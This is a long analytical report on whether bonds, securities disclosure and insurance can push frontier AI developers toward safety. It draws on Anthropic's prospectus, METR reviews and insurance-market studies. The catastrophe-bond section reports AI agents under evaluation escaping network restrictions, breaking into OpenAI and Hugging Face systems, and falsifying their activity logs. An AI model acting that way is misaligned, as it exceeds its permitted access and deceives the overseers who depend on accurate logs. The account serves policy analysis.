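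Index funds would never join a boycott, because they buy bonds roughly in proportion to how much each company has borrowed. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* warns that their holdings of AI debt grow as the companies borrow more.

Research on environmental preferences gives larger estimates than the formula, at least for bonds that investors trade among themselves. *Greenness Demand For US Corporate Bonds* (Jankowitsch, Pasler and colleagues, 2025) uses the holdings of 6,939 institutional investors between 2012 and 2022 to estimate what bond prices would have been if these investors had ignored environmental performance. The greenest companies' bonds yielded an estimated 33 basis points less than they otherwise would have, and 63 less at the peak in 2016. Insurers accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that one type of specialised buyer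 can affect yields more than its share of total wealth implies.

Investors' concerns may lower the price of a company's existing bonds without raising its borrowing costs. Kim and Pouget (2025), in *Do carbon emissions affect the cost of capital?*, examined 4,744 bonds from 334 US companies. When investors traded existing bonds, high-emission companies' yields were about 11 basis points higher than low-emission companies'. There was no statistically significant difference when companies sold new bonds, and it is the yield on new bonds that affects a company's borrowing costs. The gap in yields on new bonds was larger when a bank with a strong reputation led the sale, so investors concerned about safety might have more effect by pressing the banks that arrange sales than by selling existing bonds.

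Jankowitsch and colleagues also found that only companies that were already green became greener after investor demand rose, even though the least green companies could have saved the most by improving. Investor demand was also unreliable. It surged around the 2015 Paris climate agreement, fell below zero in 2019 and was close to zero again by the end of 2022.

Even a large increase in borrowing costs might not change what an AI company builds. The Capital Group manager doubted that a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% from AI would care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points in interest. In 2026, investors demanded extra yield from AI borrowers generally, whatever their safety record. To reward careful developers, investors would have to charge them lower rates than careless ones.

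### Bonds with a penalty for missing a target

Like the loan to the data centre operator Aligned, a sustainability-linked bond includes such a difference in its contract. The interest rate rises if the borrower misses a target, such as lower emissions by a certain year. The Italian energy company Enel sold the first prominent bond of this kind in 2019. The usual increase, called a step-up, is 25 basis points, the same as in the sample loan condition.

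Borrowers can make the penalty smaller than it looks. If a ten-year bond is tested at the end of year eight, a 25-point step-up applies for only two years and averages 5 points over the bond's life. Some borrowers also keep the right to repay the bond before the test. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, the World Bank economists ul Haq and Doumbia identified late test dates and early repayment rights as ways to weaken the penalty. *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, a study of early bonds of this kind by Kölbel and Lambillon, found that many borrowers saved more from the lower starting rate that came with the sustainability-linked label than they could lose by missing the target.

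The targets were often easy too. Borrowers set them, and many chose goals they had already announced or expected to reach. Most seem to have met the targets that came due in the first few years, so step-ups have been fairly rare. Greece's Public Power Corporation paid one of 50 basis points after missing its emissions target for 2022, when Europe's gas crisis kept coal plants running. Enel missed a 2023 emissions target and paid the usual 25 basis points on several bonds. Both companies could easily afford the extra interest, but both misses made the news, and the publicity may have mattered as much.

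Alphabet could sell a bond whose interest rate rose if an independent assessor found that Google DeepMind had released a model without the tests it had promised. The assessor could report every year, the higher rate could start at once, and Alphabet could be barred from repaying early. This would avoid the worst features of the environmental bonds. But Alphabet would have to agree to these terms, and it can already borrow without them.

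### Catastrophe bonds for AI

An ordinary bondholder loses money only if the borrower can't pay. A catastrophe bond exposes investors to a specific disaster, such as a Florida hurricane, whether or not the company behind it is healthy. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI:

1. A developer sets up an SPV, and investors buy the SPV's bonds.
2. The SPV keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
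3. The developer pays the investors interest, much as it would pay an insurance premium.
4. If a disaster meets the contract's definition, the SPV uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If not, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

The interest would include a surcharge based on a new Catastrophic Risk Index of each developer's safety practices, so a careful developer would pay less than a careless one. The bond would also help with the judgment-proof problem, because the money would already be in the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and could compensate victims even if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

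The trigger for a payout is harder to define for an AI disaster than for a hurricane, where wind speed is easy to measure. AI Frontiers considers three definitions. A court award would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some limit, would allow quick payment but might not indicate a catastrophe. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless rival. AI Frontiers favours a mixture, in which a technical event moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides who gets it.

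An incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026 suggests that the technical part would be hard to write. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recount how AI agents under evaluation got past network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have cost investors their entire investment over an incident that caused no catastrophe. It might also have been met two months before anyone noticed, because engineers saw some of the traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their activity logs, which investors and the developer would need to settle a dispute.

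**The price.** AI Frontiers guesses that investors should expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. Investors in unfamiliar disasters demand several times the expected loss as compensation, and AI Frontiers uses a multiple of four to six:

$$2\% + (4 \text{ to } 6) \times 2\% = 10\% \text{ to } 14\% \text{ a year}$$

AI Frontiers then supposes that five developers each pay about $10 million a year. At those rates, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

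Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so a surcharge that doubled the $10 million payment would cost it less than an hour and a half of revenue. A surcharge of four percentage points would have to apply to about $17 billion of bonds for this one developer to cost it 1% of its revenue. The whole market for natural catastrophe bonds had somewhat more than $50 billion outstanding in 2025. The 2% is also a guess, because there is no record of losses to base it on. If the true figure were 10%, investors who accepted 10% interest would expect to earn nothing for the risk.

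Investors like natural catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares too, so a fund holding both those shares and AI catastrophe bonds could lose on both. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, though such bets are expensive to hold while those shares rise. It also argues that a failed bond sale would be useful evidence that the risk is higher than developers assume. It might be, but investors could equally stay away because they didn't understand the bonds' trigger.

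Developers may also be reluctant to buy cover. The law does not automatically make them liable for all the harm their models cause, and a few hundred million dollars of cover would make little difference in a disaster costing hundreds of billions. AI Frontiers therefore suggests that regulators could require the bonds as a condition of a licence. This would ensure demand from developers, but it would not by itself give investors a trigger they could trust.

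### Asking questions in public

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors who want to change a company buy its shares and use the votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for the pension funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds that hold AI companies. These funds would put three questions to every developer:

- Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
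- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer would count only if it named a person, a date, a number others could measure and a power to stop that somebody had used or tested. A developer that had never used or tested such a power could still pass by admitting it. The funds would publish a list of who had answered, then vote and press the companies accordingly. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

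Weak pressure might work because the request is small. A boycott that raises a developer's borrowing costs by a few basis points will not persuade it to delay a model, but the developer would lose almost nothing by publishing the name of the person who can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to the funds' legal duty to their savers. Once someone has publicly named a risk, a fund that ignored it will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew.

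They expect many answers to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". They also accept that voluntary arrangements will not restrain an unwilling developer. Shareholder votes don't help much, because a company run by Anthropic's founders holds a majority of votes on general shareholder matters, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies through special shares. Outside investors could in principle outvote management at Amazon and Microsoft, which supply computing capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI.

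Bond investors have no vote, but they can ask the same questions before they buy. Amazon sold $63 billion of dollar-denominated bonds in 2026, by Brill's count, and will probably sell more in 2027. Microsoft sold none, so its shareholders would have to ask the questions instead.

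## What must AI companies tell investors about safety, and does disclosure change conduct?

A developer can decline to tell a pension fund who has the power to stop a model, but to sell shares to the American public it must make the disclosures that US securities law requires, and it can be sued if they are false. Anthropic made these disclosures in its prospectus of 26 October 2026, which includes about 94 pages on what might go wrong.

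### What US law asks

A company that offers shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, which tells investors about the business before they buy. SEC staff comment on drafts but don't decide whether the company is a good or safe investment. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

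Much of what AI companies must disclose depends on materiality, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, following the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*. A 1% chance of an accident that wiped out a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, is an expected loss of $9.65 billion, and few judges would call that unimportant. But the test measures an accident by its effect on the shares, so one that killed thousands of people but left the company's income intact might count for less.

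The SEC requires a section on risk factors, the material reasons an investment is risky. Its rules discourage generic warnings and, since 2020, have required a short summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. Anthropic's section is about 90 pages long.

A company can often stay silent on matters that the SEC's rules don't cover. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can be. The SEC's rules don't specifically require companies to disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests. Companies must report their total research spending, but they don't have to say how much went to safety.

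Two laws do most of the work when a statement turns out to be false:

| | Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Those in the registration statement | Any public statement connected with trading in shares or bonds |
| What an investor must show | The statement was materially false or misleading | The same, plus intent or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss |
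| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration | People who bought or sold; the SEC can also act |
| Protection for forecasts | No statutory protection in a company's first public share sale | Often protected if the company gave specific warnings |

The company has almost no defence under section 11. Its directors, and the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, so the law has already made those banks gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that 22 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, put their names on Anthropic's prospectus. Their duty to check whether Anthropic's statements about safety were true did not extend to checking the safety of its models.

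### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, or about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

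Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. The wording also matters legally, because Anthropic reported that others had concerns without stating how likely it thought the danger was. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

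Other passages are more definite. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already bypassed them. It also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. The company added that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives.

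Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would be willing to give up for safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit and are free to spend money on safety at shareholders' expense. An investor would still need a safety budget, or an account of delayed releases, to judge how often they do so.

According to Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That fits its position in June, when it backed a pause on condition that well-resourced developers in several countries stopped too (Fortune, 2026).

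Anthropic also listed its own caution as a risk. Its views on safety could bring "political backlash" or unusually harsh regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same section covers both dangerous models and excessive caution, because either could lower the share price.

### How "may imminently" became "have met"

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which roughly means that AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Reaching it can bring additional safety requirements. Within three months, Anthropic went from saying that it was below this level to saying that it had met the threshold:

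| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or its evaluator wrote |
| --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | The evaluator METR: capabilities were probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2: this model probably did not meet the threshold |
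| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic had met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the second amendment doesn't contradict the report on Mythos 5.2, because the amendment is based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible. It was also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*).

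METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and takes no payment for its assessments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks, which let METR compare the August risk report with a private version. Anthropic had said publicly that research was not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it wrote that an overall speedup of more than two "seems plausible".

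According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. If it had, the public report understated the acceleration.

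Most of METR's team settled on an estimate of about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that an investor has to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

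In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic. It agreed with the report's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The August sentence would probably survive a lawsuit because Anthropic's central estimate was below two. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. An investor could therefore cite the private text, but would have to show that the difference between 1.97 and "not yet two" mattered to a reasonable buyer of shares.

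The November wording was under greater legal pressure. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Facebook could have misled investors by warning that someone *might* misuse its users' data when it knew this had already happened. If Anthropic had met its threshold and left "may imminently meet" in the prospectus, investors could have made the same complaint. No public evidence shows whether this law, METR's report or new internal data led to the change.

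### Enforceable statements or protective boilerplate?

Investors have recovered money over false safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Shareholders sued over what Massey had told them about its safety record, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. The SEC brought a similar case against the Brazilian mining company Vale after a dam collapse killed 270 people in 2019. It accused Vale of obtaining false stability certificates and assuring investors that its dams were safe. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

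A developer that falsely told investors it had tested a model would be open to the same kind of case. Its employees would have a reason to report it, since the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Section 11 caps damages at the price at which the company sold the shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a planned sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would put the cap at about $58 billion to $64 billion. Settlements are usually a small fraction of the maximum.

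But the warnings also protect Anthropic, because the 94 pages probably already describe any AI disaster that loses shareholders money. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, since an extra warning costs little compared with what the company might lose by omitting one. As Chakravorti observes, Anthropic even warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

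Long filings can also hide important information. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) studied two decades of US company reports and found that companies that changed the wording later did worse than those that didn't. Share prices barely reacted when the changes appeared, which suggests that investors overlooked them. Journalists reported Anthropic's phrase "may imminently meet" within a day, but a less famous company would probably get less attention.

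Each reading is right about some statements. A court can test almost nothing in "Concerns have been raised", but an evaluator with access can check "We have met this threshold" because it is a claim about a named policy on a known date. A regulator who wanted more checkable statements could require companies to report whether they have met their own published thresholds.

Even then, securities law would require only that the statement be true. Anthropic could announce that it had crossed a dangerous threshold and carry on as before without breaking that law.

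On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a larger step than most readers of the October prospectus would have predicted, but it is weak evidence that disclosure changes conduct. Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, before the prospectus was public, and a pause in general release needn't stop Anthropic from using new models internally.

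### Mine safety: the same facts in a different document

A good test of whether disclosure itself changes conduct would move the same information from an obscure place to a prominent one and change nothing else. US mining came close to this in 2010. After the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. They had to list serious violations, proposed fines and deaths, and to report within four business days any order to clear a mine because of imminent danger. Anyone could already look up these records on a government website.

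*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compares mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the law. Inspectors became stricter after the explosion, but they inspected both groups, so a general crackdown should not explain a difference between them.

| Outcome at mines covered by the rule | Estimated effect |
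| --- | --- |
| Citations for safety violations | 11% lower |
| Injuries | 13% lower |
| Labour productivity | About 0.9% lower |

The fall in productivity makes the safety gains more believable. If managers had only become better at hiding injuries, there would be no obvious reason for output per worker to drop. Share prices and mutual fund holdings also moved in response to the newly prominent information, so safety probably improved because investors noticed it and managers knew they would.

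A 13% reduction in injuries is large for a rule that made no new information public. But mine safety has features that frontier AI mostly lacks. Government inspectors visit every mine and write citations in a standard form, so investors can compare owners. Injuries are also common enough to count each quarter, whereas an AI developer could report no catastrophes for years even if the risk of one were high.

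Companies may also improve only what they have to report. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied US power plants that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. These plants cut their emission rates by about 7%, but companies that also owned plants that did not have to report shifted some emissions to those plants. Similarly, a disclosure rule that covered only released AI models would leave developers free to take more risk with models they used internally. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the generation before it.

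### Conflict minerals: disclosure without an answer

The 2010 law that covered mine safety also required companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. Congress hoped embarrassment would push manufacturers to find suppliers that did not fund these groups.

Around 1,300 companies filed the first reports in 2014. In a 2015 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most could not determine where their minerals came from and none could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups. In a 2024 report, the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Violence had spread around small, informal gold mines, probably because gold is easy to carry and hard to trace.

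Conflict minerals disclosure differed from mine safety disclosure mainly in who had the information. A mine owner knows about its own accidents and can pay to prevent them. A phone maker is many contracts away from a Congolese pit, much as a lender to Lake Mariner is three contracts away from Anthropic. Disclosure by a data centre's landlord would therefore be more like conflict minerals disclosure, while disclosure by the developer would be more like mine safety disclosure.

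A US federal appeals court also struck down part of the minerals rule as unconstitutional. That part made companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", which the court said forced them to condemn their own goods. A rule that made AI developers describe their models as unsafe would invite the same challenge, but one that required them to disclose test results and incident counts should be easier to defend.

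### Do ESG rules ask about catastrophic AI?

AI safety could be covered in environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, but an American rule requiring this would probably meet the same opponents as the SEC's climate rule, and the same argument that the SEC had strayed beyond what investors need. The climate rule, adopted in March 2024, would have required large companies to report climate risks and, where material, their emissions. It never took effect. The SEC suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September an appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC decided what to do with the rule.

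Europe went further and then partly retreated. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to apply "double materiality", which means reporting both how social and environmental matters affect their finances and how their business affects people and the environment. The second duty covers harms even if they never affect the share price.

Lawmakers delayed much of the directive in 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026. It now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual sales, which excludes most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered. In December 2025, EFRAG, which drafts the reporting standards, also proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61%.

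None of the widely used disclosure standards specifically covers catastrophic AI risk. The European standards cover ten topics, from climate to business conduct, and the closest concerns the safety and privacy of consumers. The SASB standard for software companies, which originated in the US, covers data security and service failures. But the European standards also require a company to report any serious impact that the ten topics don't cover. For a potential harm, the company must consider how severe, widespread and reversible it would be, and how likely it is.

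A frontier developer that took this clause seriously would find it hard to leave out catastrophic risk. A non-European group falls under the rules if it sells more than €450 million a year in the EU and has a large enough subsidiary or branch there. That amount is less than 1% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter pace, so Anthropic may well qualify. Its first report would cover 2028, and the company would initially judge which impacts were serious enough to include.

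### Who the rules leave out

Only people who traded the shares or bonds can sue under US securities law. After the Upper Big Branch mine disaster, Massey's new owner paid $46.5 million in restitution to the families of the dead and to two injured miners, in addition to separate private settlements. Shareholders received $265 million for being misled about the mine. If an AI developer told its investors the truth about a dangerous model, people the model harmed would have no claim under securities law, though they might have one under ordinary liability law.

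Anthropic's legal form does little to fill this gap. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, but not to the public, at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to make the directors balance the public's interests against profit, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reporting so far describes efforts more than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harms to people other than shareholders. It would cover, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

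Private companies disclose much less. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, and the public waited nearly five months to read the filing. OpenAI remains private and is likely to list in 2027, according to Parekh. Until then it has no duty to publish a prospectus or quarterly reports. The anti-fraud rule still covers what it tells investors, but large investors can accept private disclosure instead of public reports.

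Investors may learn little about an AI developer's safety even when the company is publicly listed. Alphabet publishes regular reports, but it judges materiality against its whole business, so a safety failure at Google DeepMind would have to be very large to matter beside Alphabet's advertising income. Section 11 does not cover the debt that financed Anthropic's chips, because the SPV sold it privately to professional investors. Those investors can demand safety information in the contract, but nobody else has a right to see it.

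California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, takes a more direct route. It requires large frontier developers, whether listed or private, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about that risk, and the state can enforce this even if no investor has lost money. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

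## Can a frontier developer operate without insurance?

People harmed by an AI model may be able to sue its developer under ordinary liability law. The developer can buy insurance to cover those claims, but it doesn't have to. A computing project can't easily do without insurance against fires, storms and broken equipment, but that insurance pays for such damage regardless of how the models behave.

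### Property cover and liability cover

Property insurance pays the owner when something damages a building or the equipment in it. Construction insurance covers the same damage during construction. Lenders require both because the building and the chips are their collateral. If an uninsured fire destroyed a hall of chips, the SPV could no longer rent them out and its lenders could not sell them. If CoreWeave's SPV lost this cover, it could not draw any more of its loan.

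Liability insurance pays when the policyholder owes money to someone else for causing harm. A developer might need it if its model gave dangerous medical advice or helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

| | Property and construction insurance | Liability insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it pays for | Damage to buildings and equipment | Other people's claims, and often the cost of fighting them |
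| What the insurer worries about | Fire, weather, power and equipment | The policyholder's products and conduct |
| Who insists on it | Lenders | Some customers, and the law in some industries |
| What happens without it | The borrower may lose its loan | The company pays any claims itself |

Property insurance is nearly indispensable only when a project is financed with debt. If Amazon builds a data centre with its own cash, it can choose to bear the risk of fire itself.

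No general US law requires AI developers to buy liability insurance, so pressure to buy it would have to come from customers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that companies routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the right insurance. But only a handful of firms sell frontier models, and large customers often accept terms from these firms that they would refuse from any other supplier. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to lose customers for lacking a policy that its rivals can't get either.

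### Insuring a $20 billion campus

Even ordinary property cover has been hard to find for the largest sites. In *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026), a data centre specialist at the broker Gallagher says a $20 billion campus was almost impossible to insure on reasonable terms in 2023. By 2026 such campuses had become a "weekly conversation", as more insurers set money aside for them and joined together to share the risk.

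The broker Marsh arranges up to $2.7 billion of insurance for data centre construction in the UK and Europe through its Nimbus scheme. A $20 billion campus would need more than seven schemes of that size to insure its full value.

Many owners settle for less than full cover. An insurer may estimate the largest loss that one event is likely to cause and offer cover up to that amount. If a campus has ten $2 billion buildings, far enough apart that a fire would probably destroy only one, the owner might insure the whole campus for $3 billion. A flood that reached all ten would leave the lenders with a very large uninsured loss.

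Techstrong.it reports that some investors have walked away from deals because of gaps like this. Others accept the gap or ask for different protection, since lenders have little power to insist when a rich technology company is behind the deal. So when insurers can't supply enough cover, some lenders already relax the requirement to insure the building, which is probably the best-established condition in data centre lending.

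Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. Recamara describes what underwriters look at in a data centre:

- how much value sits in one place, and how many other insured campuses stand nearby
- whether the site has reliable power
- exposure to wind and flood
- expensive equipment in storage before installation, which may fall between a shipping policy and a building policy
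- how to value chips that last about seven years and may be outdated sooner

None of this involves what the tenant trains on the chips.

### Insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The insurer may still have to pay for an AI loss it never considered when it set the price, which insurers call silent cover.

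Nobody can be sure how far silent cover extends until there is a claim. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs recommended checking how cyber policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not pay for what a rogue AI agent does.

Insurers are now removing some of this uncertainty with exclusions, clauses that list losses a policy won't cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, published generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied to use AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to an April report in The Information,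 a technology news site. By July, ISO was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Some proposed AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely because a lawsuit alleged that AI was used. AIG has approval for an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

Two attempts to map the market give quite different impressions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats, such as false answers and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. That makes 1,430 combinations:

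| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position, or not relevant | 969 | — |

Leung and colleagues describe the 52.7% as an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and the contracts may cover less. The figure is also less encouraging because 14 of the 26 products exist specifically to cover AI.

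The other map, from an insurance industry research group called the Geneva Association, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with the eight main types of corporate insurance. It shows exclusions in 90 of the 112 combinations, or about 80%. Both maps can be right, because special policies may cover many AI losses that a company's ordinary policies exclude. Neither map accounts for the size of the cover, so a policy with a $25 million limit counts the same as one with a $1 billion limit.

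CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. If so, exclusions could hurt Anthropic by scaring off its customers. That had not happened by May 2026, when the ISO exclusions had been available for months and Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast. It is still early, because insurers normally add new wording only when a policy is renewed, and companies may not notice an exclusion until an insurer refuses a claim.

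Exclusions have advantages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls them a healthy correction, since they end cover that insurers never priced and make clear who bears the loss. But an insurer that excludes AI also stops collecting the claims data it would need to cover AI later. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a German insurer, expects companies to want to buy back the cover they have lost.

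### What specialist policies offer

A small market already sells that cover:

| Insurer or product | What it covers | Limit or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re's aiSure, since 2018 | A model that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree the target in advance |
| Armilla | False answers, poor performance and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million |
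| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI |

The insurer Cowbell joined them in November 2026 with a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

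AIUC's audit is close to a safety condition, because cover depends on how well a company controls its AI. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, also ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. These checks mainly suit companies that use models in their own business. A bank could pass by controlling its AI customer service agent, even if the developer of the underlying model had never tested whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

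The limits are also tiny for a frontier developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took less than seven hours, on average, to earn $50 million.

Insurers may also be covering risks that are easy to define more than those that cause incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents that found none involving model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Yet seven insurance products cover drift, and only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The incident record is probably biased toward fraud, since a company has little reason to announce that its model has slowly got worse, while a $25 million fraud tends to make the news.

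### How developers pay for harm themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That is about eight days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide frontier models.

The largest known claim against Anthropic was five times that size. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic could afford the settlement, since it was a little over 1% of the company's cash in October 2026.

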